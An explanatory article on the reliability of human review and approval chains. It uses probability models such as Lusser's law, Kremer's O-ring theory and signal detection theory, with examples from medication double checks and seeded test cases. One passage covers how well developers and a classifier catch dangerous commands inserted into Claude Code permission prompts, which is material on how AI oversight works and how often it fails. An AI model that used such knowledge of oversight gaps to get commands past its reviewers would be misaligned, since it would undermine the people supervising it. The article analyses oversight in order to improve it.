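# Reliability of human review and approval chains when reviewers differ in skill

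## What a review chain is and which probability to forecast

A review chain is a series of steps, each done by a person, that an item must pass before it counts as approved. The item can be a dose of medicine, a payment, a machined part or a command that a computer program is waiting to run. Organisations build such chains because individuals make mistakes. Adding people can make a chain safer, as organisations tend to assume, but it can also make the chain more likely to go wrong. The effect depends on what the people in the chain do and on what counts as going wrong, so a forecast has to begin by choosing which event to predict.

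### Three chains

In many hospitals, a second person must check certain high-risk drugs before a patient receives them. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), describes how to do this for chemotherapy. A pharmacist recalculates the prescribed dose, fills a syringe and compares it with the order. A nurse then recalculates the dose from the order without knowing the pharmacist's result, and compares the answer with the syringe. Between them, they should confirm the patient, drug, dose, route and time.

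Multi-signature approval, such as requiring two officers to sign a payment, usually follows an all-must-approve rule. An item passes only if every reviewer approves it. What each signature confirms is often unclear. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, a study of 16 hospital trusts in England, found one trust where the policy's second signature was meant to confirm the right patient, drug and pump settings. The nurses in the focus group thought it confirmed only the contents of the bag or syringe.

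The third chain has one human reviewer, a developer using Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the developer for permission before it acts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

The law is also starting to require such chains. Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, forbids acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. Uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where the law deems the requirement disproportionate. The requirement does not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of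 the EU AI Act*, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed it from 2 August 2026.

### Chain success and escape

Chain success is the event that everyone in the chain does their own step correctly. It is the right event to forecast when each person does a different job and the result depends on all of them. Medication is an example, since one person prescribes a drug, another dispenses it, and another administers it. *Medication-related adverse events in health care*, a narrative overview, reports errors in about 7% of prescriptions and 19.1% of the opportunities for error in administration.

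An event tree lays this out as a series of forks. Out of 1,000 orders, 930 are correct at the prescribing fork and 70 are wrong. Of those 930, about 752 get through the bedside fork without error and 178 do not, so about 75% of orders follow the only error-free path through the tree. This figure is rough, because the two rates come from different studies and the sketch leaves out every step in between. Each further step adds a fork at which an order can leave the error-free path, so the probability of chain success can only fall or stay level as the chain grows.

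An escape is an error that gets past every reviewer who could have caught it. Its tree starts from an error that already exists, and each added reviewer adds a fork where the error can be stopped, so the probability of an escape falls as the chain grows. If 10% of doses are wrong and a double check detects 95% of errors, both ISMP figures, then 100 of every 1,000 doses are wrong, the checker stops 95 and five go through, an error rate of 0.5%. A further checker who caught 95% of those five would leave about one wrong dose in 4,000. But 95% is the top of ISMP's range. One simulation ISMP lists found that second nurses caught only 15% of wrong-patient errors when their checklist did not prompt them to verify identity.

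Which tree applies depends on the number of comparisons, whoever makes them, and job titles and signatures are a poor guide to that number. *What are we doing when we double check?* (Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach, 2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two different sources, such as a prescription and a label, and a double check as the same comparison made twice.

At the trust with the ambiguous signature, if both signatories inspect the contents of the bag, both must miss a wrong drug for it to reach the patient. If only one of them looks at the pump, a wrong setting gets through when that one person misses it, even though the form carries two signatures. Each kind of fault therefore needs its own tree. Some faults get no effective check. Two nurses who each compare the label with the prescription will both pass a prescription that was wrong to begin with. Finding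 that error takes what Pfeiffer and colleagues call a plausibility review, in which someone judges the order against their own knowledge.

The same caution applies to the oversight of AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight divided among an operator who watches individual outputs, an expert who reviews borderline cases and a compliance officer who monitors how the operators and developers communicate. Although there are three overseers, perhaps only one of them checks an ordinary output.

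### Measuring a reviewer

A reviewer can pass a faulty item or reject a sound one, so describing a reviewer's accuracy takes two numbers. The catch rate is the share of faulty items that the reviewer rejects or flags, and the miss rate is one minus the catch rate. The false rejection rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer rejects or flags. Prevalence is the share of items reaching the reviewer that are faulty. It describes the work rather than the reviewer, and it changes along a chain. In the ISMP example, one in ten doses reaching the first checker is wrong, compared with about one in 200 reaching the next.

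When every reviewer must approve an item, a faulty item gets through only if all of them miss the fault, but a single wrong rejection is enough to stop a sound one. If three reviewers each wrongly reject 5% of sound items, and their errors are independent, together they will stop about 14% of sound items.

The most natural single score, the share of decisions that were correct, hides all of this. Suppose 1% of items are faulty. A reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time and catches nothing. Now take a careful reviewer with a catch rate of 90% and a false rejection rate of 2%. Of 10,000 items, 100 are faulty and this reviewer stops 90 of them. Of the 9,900 sound ones the reviewer wrongly stops 198. That makes 9,792 correct decisions, or 97.9%, which is a worse score than the one for not looking. With prevalence *p*, catch rate *c* and false rejection rate *f*, the score is

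share correct = *pc* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*).

When *p* is small, the second term is much larger than the first. If 1% of items are faulty, a reviewer who catches 90% of faults scores higher on this measure than one who approves everything only if they wrongly reject fewer than about one in 110 sound items.

Approval rates have the same defect. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic reads as a sign that many click through by reflex. They may well do so, but the approval rate can't establish it, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if one command in a thousand were dangerous. An experiment in the same article provides direct evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%.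 The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People guarding their own files might do better, since the testers were not working on their own projects.

Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The company was arguing for making that classifier the default. It published no false rejection rate for either side of the comparison, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

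Two reviewers' errors are independent if an error by one does not change the probability that the other errs on the same item. In these counts, the classifier missed 116 commands. The testers would have caught about 16 of those if their errors had been independent of the classifier's, but they caught six. The errors were dependent, meaning that where one reviewer erred, the other was more likely than usual to err as well. Perhaps some commands looked more innocent than others. A forecast that multiplied the two miss rates would have predicted about 100 commands missed by both, but there were 110.

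ISMP uses "independent" differently, for a procedure in which two people check separately and neither knows the other's result. Separation helps because a colleague who holds up a syringe and announces its contents suggests the answer to the checker. It doesn't guarantee statistical independence, since, as ISMP notes, a confusing label can mislead both people even when they check separately. Pfeiffer and colleagues go further and argue that a comparison can never be fully independent, because the checker has to read one piece of information before comparing it with the other, and that first reading creates an expectation.

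### Roush's puzzle

Roush (2013), in *Justification and the Growth of Error*, starts from the common view in philosophy that every added step of fallible reasoning adds potential error. In her example, a painting passes through fifteen pairs of hands on its way to auction. If each handover is 99% reliable, the chance that the painting at the end is the real one is only guaranteed to be at least about 86%. Few buyers would stake millions on that, so a buyer brings an expert, who is a sixteenth fallible step. Nobody believes that hiring an expert, checking a proof or asking a mechanic about a battery leaves us worse off, but that would follow if every step multiplied the probability by another fraction below one.

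Distinguishing chain success from escape resolves most of the puzzle. The fifteen handovers are different jobs that must all go right. The expert instead looks for a fault that the handovers may have introduced, and a fake reaches the buyer only if the expert misses it.

The pessimistic arithmetic is correct, but it gives the probability of a different event. In an invented example, 860 of 1,000 such paintings are genuine and 140 are fake, and an expert catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly rejects 5% of the genuine works. The expert passes 817 genuine paintings and 14 fakes. Adding the expert lowers the probability that everyone involved gets it right from 86% to 82%, but it raises the share of genuine works among the paintings bought from 86% to 98%. A buyer cares about the second figure, though a seller whose genuine painting is among the 43 rejected may care more about the first.

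Roush similarly holds that multiplying is correct when the conclusion is a conjunction, a claim that several things are all true. Chain success is such a claim. For a single conclusion, she replaces multiplication with the rule of total probability, which also counts the ways to end up right after a step goes wrong. Say I am 80% sure that a mechanic is 90% reliable, and he tells me I need a new battery. Multiplying gives 0.72. But if I have misjudged him, the battery may still need replacing, and with no other evidence, Roush sets that chance at one half. The total is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.82. In a review chain, the extra term comes mostly from people who catch and correct earlier mistakes. Roush observes that it is close to zero for the painting without an expert, because nobody who receives a fake can pass on a genuine work.

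Her account of the expert is less convincing. She argues that if the buyer's belief depends completely on the expert's opinion, the earlier handovers are irrelevant. But if the expert is fallible, they still matter, because they determine what share of the paintings reaching the expert are fake. If half the paintings reaching the same expert were fake, only about 90% of those the expert passed would be genuine, down from 98%.

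Her conditions for a useful double check are also stricter than they need to be. One requires that a sound step be at least as likely to pass two checks as one. Passing both can never be more likely than passing the first, so the condition holds only when the second check raises no false alarms, and the art expert above would fail it. A weaker condition is enough. Let *c* and *f* be the second reviewer's catch rate and false rejection rate, counted only over items that the first reviewer passed. The second check leaves a fraction 1 − *c* of the faulty items and 1 − *f* of the sound ones, so the approved pile gets purer whenever *c* is greater than *f*, that is, whenever the second reviewer rejects faulty items at a higher rate than sound ones. This condition is easy to meet, but meeting it does not mean that the gain is worth the sound items lost.

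The two events don't settle one case, which needs Roush's answer. Filling the gaps in a proof adds steps without adding a checker, yet it can make the conclusion safer. Roush explains that several small inferences replace one large one, which removes the large one's risk. Review steps can work the same way. If one person follows a vague instruction to "check the syringe" correctly 90% of the time, and three specific checks that replace it each go right 98% of the time, chain success rises to 94% even though the chain is longer. ISMP reports that checklists naming the exact items to verify work better than general ones. Roush adds that smaller steps can have the opposite effect for a skilled person, who may handle large steps reliably but get bored or lost in a long run of small ones.

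## Calculating the effect of more steps and of unequal skill

### Equal reviewers

The figure of 94% for the three syringe checks comes from multiplying 0.98 by itself three times. The same calculation works for a chain of any length, provided that the people in it are equally reliable and their errors are independent. Let *p* be the probability that a person does their step correctly. (In the formula for the share of correct decisions, *p* stood for prevalence. From here on it means reliability.) In a chain of *n* steps,

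chain success = *p*ⁿ.

With *p* at 95%, a chain succeeds 77% of the time over five steps, 60% over ten and 36% over twenty.

A quick way to approximate a chain's reliability is to add up the error rates and subtract the total from 100%. Five steps with a 5% error rate each give 75%. If errors are independent, the result is always a little low, because a chain with two errors is counted twice, and the gap grows as the error rates add up. Ten such steps give 50% instead of 60%. The result is still a lower bound when errors are dependent, because the chance that at least one step goes wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. The ten-step chain also has an upper bound of 95%, because a whole chain can't succeed more often than any one of its steps. A forecaster who knows nothing about dependence can therefore only put the chain's reliability between 50% and 95%, and would have to assume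 independence to get 60%.

Designers usually start with a target success rate for the whole chain and work out how reliable each person must be. To reach a target of *T* over *n* steps, each person needs a reliability of *T*^(1/*n*). For a target of 90%, that means 97.9% over five steps, 98.95% over ten and 99.5% over twenty. The maximum error rate per person is then about 2.1%, 1.05% and 0.53%, so doubling the number of steps roughly halves it.

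Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, calculated how a missile's reliability depends on the number and reliability of its components. A missile with 50 components, all of which must work and each of which is 99% reliable, works 60% of the time. With 300 such components, it works 5% of the time. Air forces generally accepted that about 5% of piloted flights would abort, so Carhart also calculated how reliable a missile's parts must be to match that rate. With five large components, such as the motor and the guidance system, each can fail 1% of the time, but with fifty smaller ones, each can fail only 0.1% of the time. Carhart defined the problem to cover people as well as hardware, including those who test, maintain and launch the missile.

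Engineers call the product rule Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, although mathematicians had been multiplying independent probabilities long before him. According to a popular version of its origin in *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994), the first ten V-1s, German flying bombs of the Second World War, all blew up at launch or came down too early, in the English Channel, even though their makers had tried to use good parts. Wernher von Braun's group then called in Lusser, a mathematician, who quickly derived the rule.

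Some of this is wrong. Lusser was an aircraft designer who helped design the V-1 at the Fieseler company while von Braun was building its rival, the V-2. According to the *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1*, he was in the V-1 test programme in 1941. By the mid-1950s, according to The American Spectator's *Lusser’s Law*, he was head of the reliability section at Redstone Arsenal, von Braun's development centre in Alabama. He formalised his theory there, but Carhart had already presented the same multiplication in 1952.

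Lusser also concluded that von Braun's plans to reach the Moon and Mars would fail because the spacecraft would be too complex, but astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969. Although the multiplication was correct, a forecast of this kind holds *p* fixed, and people can improve the parts of a long chain or add spares.

In *Implementation*, the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky applied the product rule to the clearances a government programme needs, which made it hard to see how any programme succeeds. Bowen (1982) was much more optimistic, because officials can try again after a refusal, package several clearances together, or build a bandwagon, where one approval makes the next more likely. If each of ten clearances has an 80% chance, the chance of getting all ten is 11%. If officials can appeal each refusal once, at the same odds, the chance of each clearance rises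 to 96% and the chance of getting all ten rises to 66%.

Retrying is less useful in a review chain because it helps faulty items pass as well as sound ones. If authors resubmit rejected items unchanged, and a reviewer with a 90% catch rate judges each submission independently, 19% of faulty items pass within two attempts, compared with 10% in one.

Before using the formula, one has to decide what counts as a step. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) gives the example of waiting on a table, which can be treated as one task with a reliability of 0.97 or as three tasks (taking the order, serving the food and collecting the bill) with a reliability of about 0.99 each. The product is the same. Kremer also sees no reason why mistakes should become more likely if one worker puts on the bolt and another the nut. Dividing the same work into more steps doesn't make a chain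 riskier unless it adds things that can go wrong, so it is a mistake to keep the old *p* for each smaller step. If the division creates new work, such as a handover at which information can get lost, that work is an additional step and needs its own error rate.

### A different named person at each step

Reviewers are rarely equally reliable. Let *m* be their mean reliability and *s* the skill spread, which is the standard deviation of their true reliability. Estimating *s* takes care, because test results would differ by chance even if all reviewers were equally reliable. Treating every reviewer as average gives an estimate of *m*ⁿ for a chain of *n* steps. This estimate can be too high, too low or exactly right, depending on how reviewers are assigned to the steps.

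Suppose that five named people do one step each. Four have a reliability of 0.99 and the fifth has 0.79. The shortcut of using the mean, 0.95, for every step gives a chain reliability of 77.4%. Multiplying the five actual reliabilities gives 75.9%.

The shortcut errs in this direction whenever the people differ, by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. The proof is short. For any positive number *x*, the natural logarithm ln *x* is at most *x* − 1, and the two are equal only when *x* is 1. Let *x* be each person's reliability divided by the mean, and add up over everyone in the chain:

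ln(*p*₁/*m*) + … + ln(*p*ₙ/*m*) ≤ (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ)/*m* − *n* = *n* − *n* = 0.

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the ratio of true chain success to *m*ⁿ. This is never above zero, so true chain success never exceeds *m*ⁿ and equals it only if everyone has the same reliability.

To see how large the loss is, keep one more term of the logarithm, −(*x* − 1)²/2. This gives

chain success ≈ *m*ⁿ × (1 − *ns*²/(2*m*²)).

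In the example, *s* is 0.08 and the factor is 0.982, which lowers the estimate from 77.4% to 76.0%, close to the exact answer. The approximation is for a forecaster who knows only the mean and the spread. Anyone who knows each person's reliability can multiply those figures instead.

Unequal skill lowers chain success by only 1.5 percentage points, even though one of the five reviewers makes 21 times as many errors as each of the others. For a fixed set of reviewers, average skill matters far more than how much skill varies among them. But the average doesn't show where to improve the chain. Replacing the weak reviewer with another at 0.99 raises chain success from 75.9% to 95.1%, while making one of the strong reviewers perfect raises it only to 76.7%. With the weak reviewer in place, chain success can't exceed 79%, however good the other four become.

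### A fresh draw for each step

Many organisations give each item to whoever is free, so they don't know in advance who will handle it. If the pool is large and the person for each step is drawn independently, average chain success is exactly *m*ⁿ, whatever the skill spread.

When people are assigned to steps independently, unequal skill doesn't change a chain's average success rate, because the average of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their averages. For example, suppose half the people in a pool have a reliability of 0.99 and half 0.91, so the mean is 0.95 and the skill spread is 0.04. In a chain of two steps, a quarter of the teams have two strong people and succeed 98.01% of the time, half are mixed and succeed 90.09% of the time, and a quarter have two weak people and succeed 82.81% of the time. The average is 90.25%, or 0.95 squared, which is the success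 rate of a team of two people who each have a reliability of 0.95.

Individual chains still differ in their chance of success. Over ten steps, the average is 59.9%, and about two chains in three have four to six strong people and a chance between 55% and 65%.

The result is different for a small pool. If a department has ten people, five of each kind, and each does one of the ten steps, shuffling their order has no effect. The result is 59.3%, the same as for a line-up of named people.

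### One person, or a team of equals, throughout

Now suppose one person does all ten steps, or ten equally skilled people do them. Half of these chains have a success rate of 0.99 per step and succeed 90.4% of the time. The other half have a rate of 0.91 per step and succeed 38.9% of the time. The average is 64.7%, almost five percentage points above *m*ⁿ.

This follows from Jensen's inequality, which states that for any curve that bends upwards, the average height of points on the curve is at least the height of the curve at their average. With two or more steps, *p*ⁿ is such a curve. It therefore never falls below the straight line that touches it at *m*:

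*p*ⁿ ≥ *m*ⁿ + *nm*ⁿ⁻¹(*p* − *m*).

Average both sides over the pool. The last term disappears, because deviations from a mean cancel out, and what remains is that average chain success is at least *m*ⁿ. The next term in the expansion gives the approximate size of the gain:

average chain success ≈ *m*ⁿ × (1 + *n*(*n* − 1)*s*²/(2*m*²)).

For the ten-step chain, the factor is 1.08. Because the factor depends on *n*(*n* − 1), the gain is negligible in short chains and large in long ones. Over two steps, it is less than 0.2 percentage points. Over fifty steps, the same pool averages 31%, while the shortcut gives 8%. The approximation is also inaccurate at that length, giving 24%, so for long chains it is better to average the actual values of *p*ⁿ.

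Intuitively, each correct step is evidence that the person doing the chain is strong, which raises the probability that the next step will also be correct. Someone drawn at random from this pool has a 95% probability of getting the first step right. If that person gets the first nine steps right, the probability for the tenth is 96.4%.

The average of 64.7% is the right forecast for a single chain when nobody knows who will do it, but it is a poor forecast of any one person's success rate over a year, since nobody in the pool succeeds about 65% of the time. The forecast should also change quickly as a person's results are observed. After one successful ten-step chain, the probability that the same person succeeds with the next is 75%, and after one failure it is 46%.

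These arrangements differ in only one respect, which is how strongly the skill at one step goes with the skill at another. The measure of this is covariance, which is positive when strong people tend to work with strong people and negative when they tend to work with weak ones. To a good approximation,

average chain success ≈ *m*ⁿ × (1 + *C*/*m*²),

where *C* is the sum of the covariances over all pairs of steps. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. With independent draws each covariance is zero. With one person throughout, each is *s*². In a fixed group where everyone does one step, each is −*s*²/(*n* − 1), because a strong person who takes one step is no longer available for the others, and the sum comes to −*ns*²/2.

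This also covers the cases in between, where an organisation tries to form teams of equals but can't see skill directly. Kremer models this with a test score that mixes true skill and random error. Compared with perfect sorting, the covariance between teammates with the same score is multiplied by the share of score variation that comes from true skill. (Kremer works with logarithms, but for a small skill spread the result is nearly the same.) If a test sorts people from the half-and-half pool into strong and weak groups and puts 85% of them in the right one, ten-step teams formed within each group succeed about 62% of the time on average, roughly halfway between random assignment and perfect sorting.

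### Escapes

If the reviewers are equally good and independent, the probability that a fault gets past all of them is the miss rate raised to the power of the number of reviewers. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of faults let 4% through. To let only 0.1% through, two reviewers would each need a miss rate of about 3.2%, while three could each miss 10%.

Carhart used the same arithmetic for spare parts. If a guidance system fails a quarter of the time, and a second one takes over when it does, both fail in one flight out of sixteen, and reliability rises from 75% to 94%. He added that the device that switches between them must itself be reliable. Similarly, a review chain depends on somebody acting when a reviewer flags an item. Two reviewers who each miss 20% will flag 96% of faulty items between them. If colleagues let through one flagged item in twenty, the share of faulty items that escape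 rises from 4% to nearly 9%.

When reviewers differ, the formulas above still apply, with *m* and *s* now the mean and standard deviation of the miss rates, and they are exact for pairs. Suppose half the reviewers miss 5% of faults and half miss 35%, giving a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A pair with one reviewer of each kind lets through 0.05 × 0.35, or 1.75%, of faults. Two good reviewers let through 0.25% and two poor ones 12.25%, so pairs of equally skilled reviewers average 6.25%. Pairs drawn at random average 4%, the square of the mean.

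The inequalities therefore have the same direction as before, but fewer escapes are better. Grouping people of equal skill raises average chain success when they do different jobs, and raises the average number of escapes when they check the same thing.

The proportional effects are also very different. Suppose the same four people, each 95% or 65% reliable, work in pairs where each person does a separate step instead of checking the other's work. Mixed pairs succeed 61.75% of the time and pairs of equals 66.25% on average. The gap is 4.5 percentage points, the same as for escapes. That is a modest change to a success rate in the sixties, but it means that pairs of equals have 3.6 times as many escapes as mixed pairs. A forecaster who ignores the skill spread will often be only slightly wrong about the success of a short chain but badly wrong about escapes.

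All of these escape figures were calculated by multiplying miss rates, which is correct only if reviewers miss errors independently. Many reviewers miss the same hard items, so the true figures would be higher.

### Grouping people by skill

Kremer's "The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development" is named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. In his model, a product requires *n* tasks, and its expected value is proportional to the workers' skills multiplied together. A worker's skill at a task is the share of the product's full value expected to remain after the worker performs it. A skill of 0.95 may mean a 5% chance of ruining the product or a certainty of losing 5% of its value. Extra workers can't make up for low skill in the model, so two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one.

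Under these assumptions, firms end up with workers of similar skill, because a skilled worker is worth most to a firm whose other workers are skilled. In the ten-step chain, replacing a person at 0.91 with one at 0.99 adds 7.3 percentage points to chain success if the other nine are at 0.99. If the other nine are at 0.91, it adds only 3.4 points, because the chain will probably fail at another step. The firm with the more skilled workers can therefore outbid the other for the 0.99 worker. Kremer uses this result to explain labour-market patterns, such as why secretaries at investment banks earn more than those at retail banks.

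The theory describes what a competitive market does, but Kremer shows that the outcome is also the efficient one, so it bears on a manager who divides people into teams. Take two people for one task, with skills *a* and *b*, and two for another, with skills *c* and *d*, where *a* is greater than *b* and *c* is greater than *d*. The sorted teams beat the mixed ones by

(*ac* + *bd*) − (*ad* + *bc*) = (*a* − *b*)(*c* − *d*),

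which is always positive. With twenty people from the half-and-half pool and two ten-step chains to staff, sorting gives 65 successes per 100 items, and mixing gives 59.

Sorting also leaves one team succeeding 90% of the time and the other 39%. This suits an organisation that can send its important items to the strong team, but one that owes every patient or customer the same standard might reasonably prefer a 59% success rate for everybody.

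Kremer's model also implies that the most skilled people should work on the longest processes, where there are more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a strong team takes a ten-step chain and a weak team takes a two-step chain. The strong team succeeds 90% of the time and the weak team 83%. If they swap chains, the strong team succeeds 98% of the time, but the weak team succeeds only 39% of the time.

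Kremer also considers processes in which workers can spot a ruined item and stop working on it. He puts the most skilled people last, because a late mistake destroys more finished work. His example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he added the face and hands. Suppose that two people with success rates of 0.79 and 0.99 each spend an hour on every item they receive, and that 100 items come in. About 78 come out sound in either order. The work takes 179 hours with the weaker person first, because only 79 items reach the second stage, and 199 hours with the stronger person first.

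The advice about teams reverses when checking is redundant, and it is then best to pair the most skilled reviewer with the least skilled. Kremer mentions this case near the end of the paper, using the example of two pilots, one of whom is there in case the other fails. The algebra is the same as before, except that the letters now stand for miss rates and the aim is to make the total small. For example, replacing a second reviewer who misses 35% of faults with one who misses 5% cuts escapes by 10.5 percentage points if the first reviewer misses 35%, but by only 1.5 points if the first reviewer misses 5%, because there is little left to catch.

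| How people come to work together | Chain success: ten different steps, people at 99% or 91% | Escapes: two checks of the same item, miss rates of 5% or 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of strong and weak people | 59.3% | 1.75% |
| A fresh draw for each step | 59.9% | 4% |
| People of equal skill | 64.7% on average | 6.25% on average |

How to pair officers who sign payments therefore depends on whether they check the same thing. If one confirms that the goods arrived and the other confirms the bank details, they do different jobs, and Kremer's main result implies that the two best officers should work together. If both compare the same invoice with the same order, each good officer should work with a poor one.

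Mixed pairs of checkers also wrongly stop more sound items when every checker must approve. A sound item then passes only if both checkers approve it, so their approval rates multiply, as in any chain of steps that must all succeed. Suppose that one kind of reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of sound items and the other 10%. A mixed pair passes 88.2% of sound items, while pairs of the same kind pass 88.5% on average. This difference is small next to the 4.5 points gained on faulty items, but there are usually many more sound items. If 1% of 10,000 items are faulty, mixing the pairs prevents four or five escapes and wrongly stops about 32 more sound items. That trade is worthwhile for chemotherapy doses but may not be for expense claims.

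### The common rate adjustment

Human reliability analysis, the branch of safety engineering that estimates the probability of human errors, also accounts for the effect of one person doing every step. Engineers in this field often need the probability of several errors rather than several successes. For example, if a technician calibrates three sensors, any one of which can shut down a reactor, the plant loses this protection only if the technician gets all three wrong.

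Suppose that half of all technicians make this error 1% of the time and half make it 9% of the time. The same technician does all three steps, so the chance of three errors is the average of the cubes of 1% and 9%, or about one in 2,700. That is 2.9 times as high as the one in 8,000 found by cubing the mean rate of 5%. The ratio grows with the number of errors, from 1.6 for two to 9.4 for five and nearly 180 for ten.

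Lewis and Stine (1989) introduced the correction for this in *Hidden dependence in human errors* and called it the common rate adjustment. They proposed it as a refinement of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), the method from which human reliability analysis grew. THERP already assumed that error rates follow a distribution instead of taking a single value. Lewis and Stine pointed out that estimates for several errors within one activity should be consistent with that assumption. They found that the effect was fairly modest overall, but that events involving very many errors were more probable than analysts had anticipated. The ratios for the technicians follow the same pattern.

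Any one technician's errors are independent, but they become dependent for a forecaster who doesn't know which technician is at work. Seeing one error raises the forecaster's probability that the technician is from the careless half from 50% to 90%, and the probability of a second error from 5% to 8.2%. A forecaster who already knew the technician's own error rate would not need to adjust the probability of a second error.

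In THERP's standard treatment of dependence, an analyst instead adjusts the failure probability of a later action for the influence of an earlier one, using five levels that start at zero dependence (Yang and Park, 2026, *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*). *A Dynamic Approach to Modeling Dependence Between Human Failure Events*, from Idaho National Laboratory, criticises the underlying idea that "error begets error". It attributes dependence to performance shaping factors that the actions share, which are conditions such as stress or poor equipment that make mistakes more likely. The common rate adjustment is closer to this second view because it also attributes dependence to something the errors share.

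Error rates also vary for reasons other than skill. Analysts usually assign one error probability to each category of task, but Greco, Podofillini and Dang note that the probability also varies within a category, for example between scenarios and between plants. Jensen's inequality applies to any such variation. An analyst who multiplies a category's average error rate by itself will therefore underestimate the probability of several errors in the same plant, even if everyone there is equally skilled.

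Lewis and Stine's other refinement, the synchrony adjustment, deals with variation over time. Otherwise unrelated activities can follow the same cycle, so that errors in both become likely at the same times. Lewis and Stine found that adjusting for this could substantially raise the estimated probability of two systems being out of action together, and by more than the common rate adjustment did.

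The same thing can happen when two reviewers are equally skilled. If each misses 5% of faults in the morning and 35% in the afternoon, and both check every item within the same half-day, 6.25% of faults get past both, more than the 4% calculated from each reviewer's daily average of 20%. If every item instead gets one check in the morning and one in the afternoon, 1.75% get past both.

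## Testing reviewers on cases with known answers

The formulas for chains need figures for how reliable the reviewers are. Ordinary records rarely supply them, because nobody knows how many of the approved items were faulty. An organisation can get these figures by placing test items with known answers, called seeded cases, among a reviewer's work and recording which ones the reviewer rejects.

### Building the test

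A test starts with a written definition of a fault. Without one, two equally careful reviewers can get different scores because they apply different standards. *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) describes a test for inspectors at US nuclear weapons sites, who judged small foil tabs used in detonation-critical components. The size of a fold in the foil determined whether it counted as a defect. The inspectors trained to 90% accuracy before they started, so a low score was less likely to mean that someone had misunderstood the rules.

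Whoever tests reviewers on cases with known answers has to establish those answers by better means than the reviewers will have. For a mammogram test described in *Surgical and Radiology Trainees' Proficiency in Reading Mammograms*, biopsies confirmed the cancers, and at least two senior radiologists had to agree on the healthy cases over two rounds of screening. Other fields have nothing like a biopsy. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) built an AI system that scores teaching videos, then altered 34 of its scores to see whether human experts would object. They had to discard eight of the altered scores because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error took knowledge from outside the video.

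The catch rate on a test depends on which faults the test contains. In See's preliminary results, accuracy ranged from about 10% for some types of fault to 90% for others. If a test had equal numbers of faults of these two types, inspectors would catch 50% overall. If nine in ten faults in real work were the easy type, the same inspectors would catch 82%. A good test covers the range of difficulty and records results for each type separately, so a forecaster can reweight them to match the mix in real work.

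Faults that are easy to plant may not be the important ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers that used 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Making good errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. For example, the test's designers cut one paper's explanation of how its main outcome was calculated. The filter that Dong and colleagues used shows the opposite risk. One of their unaltered videos placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, and all twelve experts had accepted the explanation. A test that leaves out faults requiring outside knowledge will probably overstate how much these experts catch.

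The test also needs sound items, or a reviewer who rejected everything would get full marks. Ideally, the sound items differ from the faulty ones only in lacking the fault. *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015) describes a test of airport security officers that used X-rays of 99 bags containing bombs or bomb parts, and of the same bags with the threats removed. These were mixed with X-rays of 802 ordinary bags, so about 10% of the 1,000 images contained a threat. In the UK, everyone who reads breast-screening mammograms must take part in a test scheme called PERFORMS, which issues sets of 60 cases twice a year, usually with a high share of difficult cancers. *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) reports that the scheme added an optional set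 in 2021 about features that don't need further investigation, because readers were recalling more and more healthy women for further tests.

Reviewers may look harder if they know which items are tests, so it is better to hide the tests among real items. Many airports use threat image projection, which adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to X-rays of real luggage. Missing one of these does no harm because it exists only on the screen. In a pharmacy, someone would have to intercept a wrong dose planted as a test before it reached a patient. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that some projected images look unrealistic, and an officer who recognises one as fake can get credit for a detection without being able to spot a real bomb. Dong and colleagues told their experts that the AI could be wrong,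 but not that anyone had altered its scores, and the altered scores looked the same as the rest.

### Strictness and skill

The tester should score the catch rate and the false rejection rate separately. A reviewer can raise both by rejecting more items, so signal detection theory distinguishes a reviewer's strictness from their ability to tell faulty items from sound ones.

The theory assumes that every item gives the reviewer an impression of how faulty it is. Impressions of sound items form a bell curve centred on zero, and those of faulty items form a bell curve of the same width with a higher centre. The distance between the centres, measured in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity, written *d*′ ("d-prime"), which is higher for more skilled reviewers. The reviewer rejects any item whose impression exceeds a threshold *t*, which is lower for stricter reviewers.

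Both can be calculated from the catch rate *c* and the false rejection rate *f*. Let *z* be the function that turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. The share of sound items above the threshold is *f*, which means that *t* = −*z*(*f*). The share of faulty items above it is *c*, which means that *d*′ − *t* = *z*(*c*). Adding the two equations gives

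*d*′ = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*).

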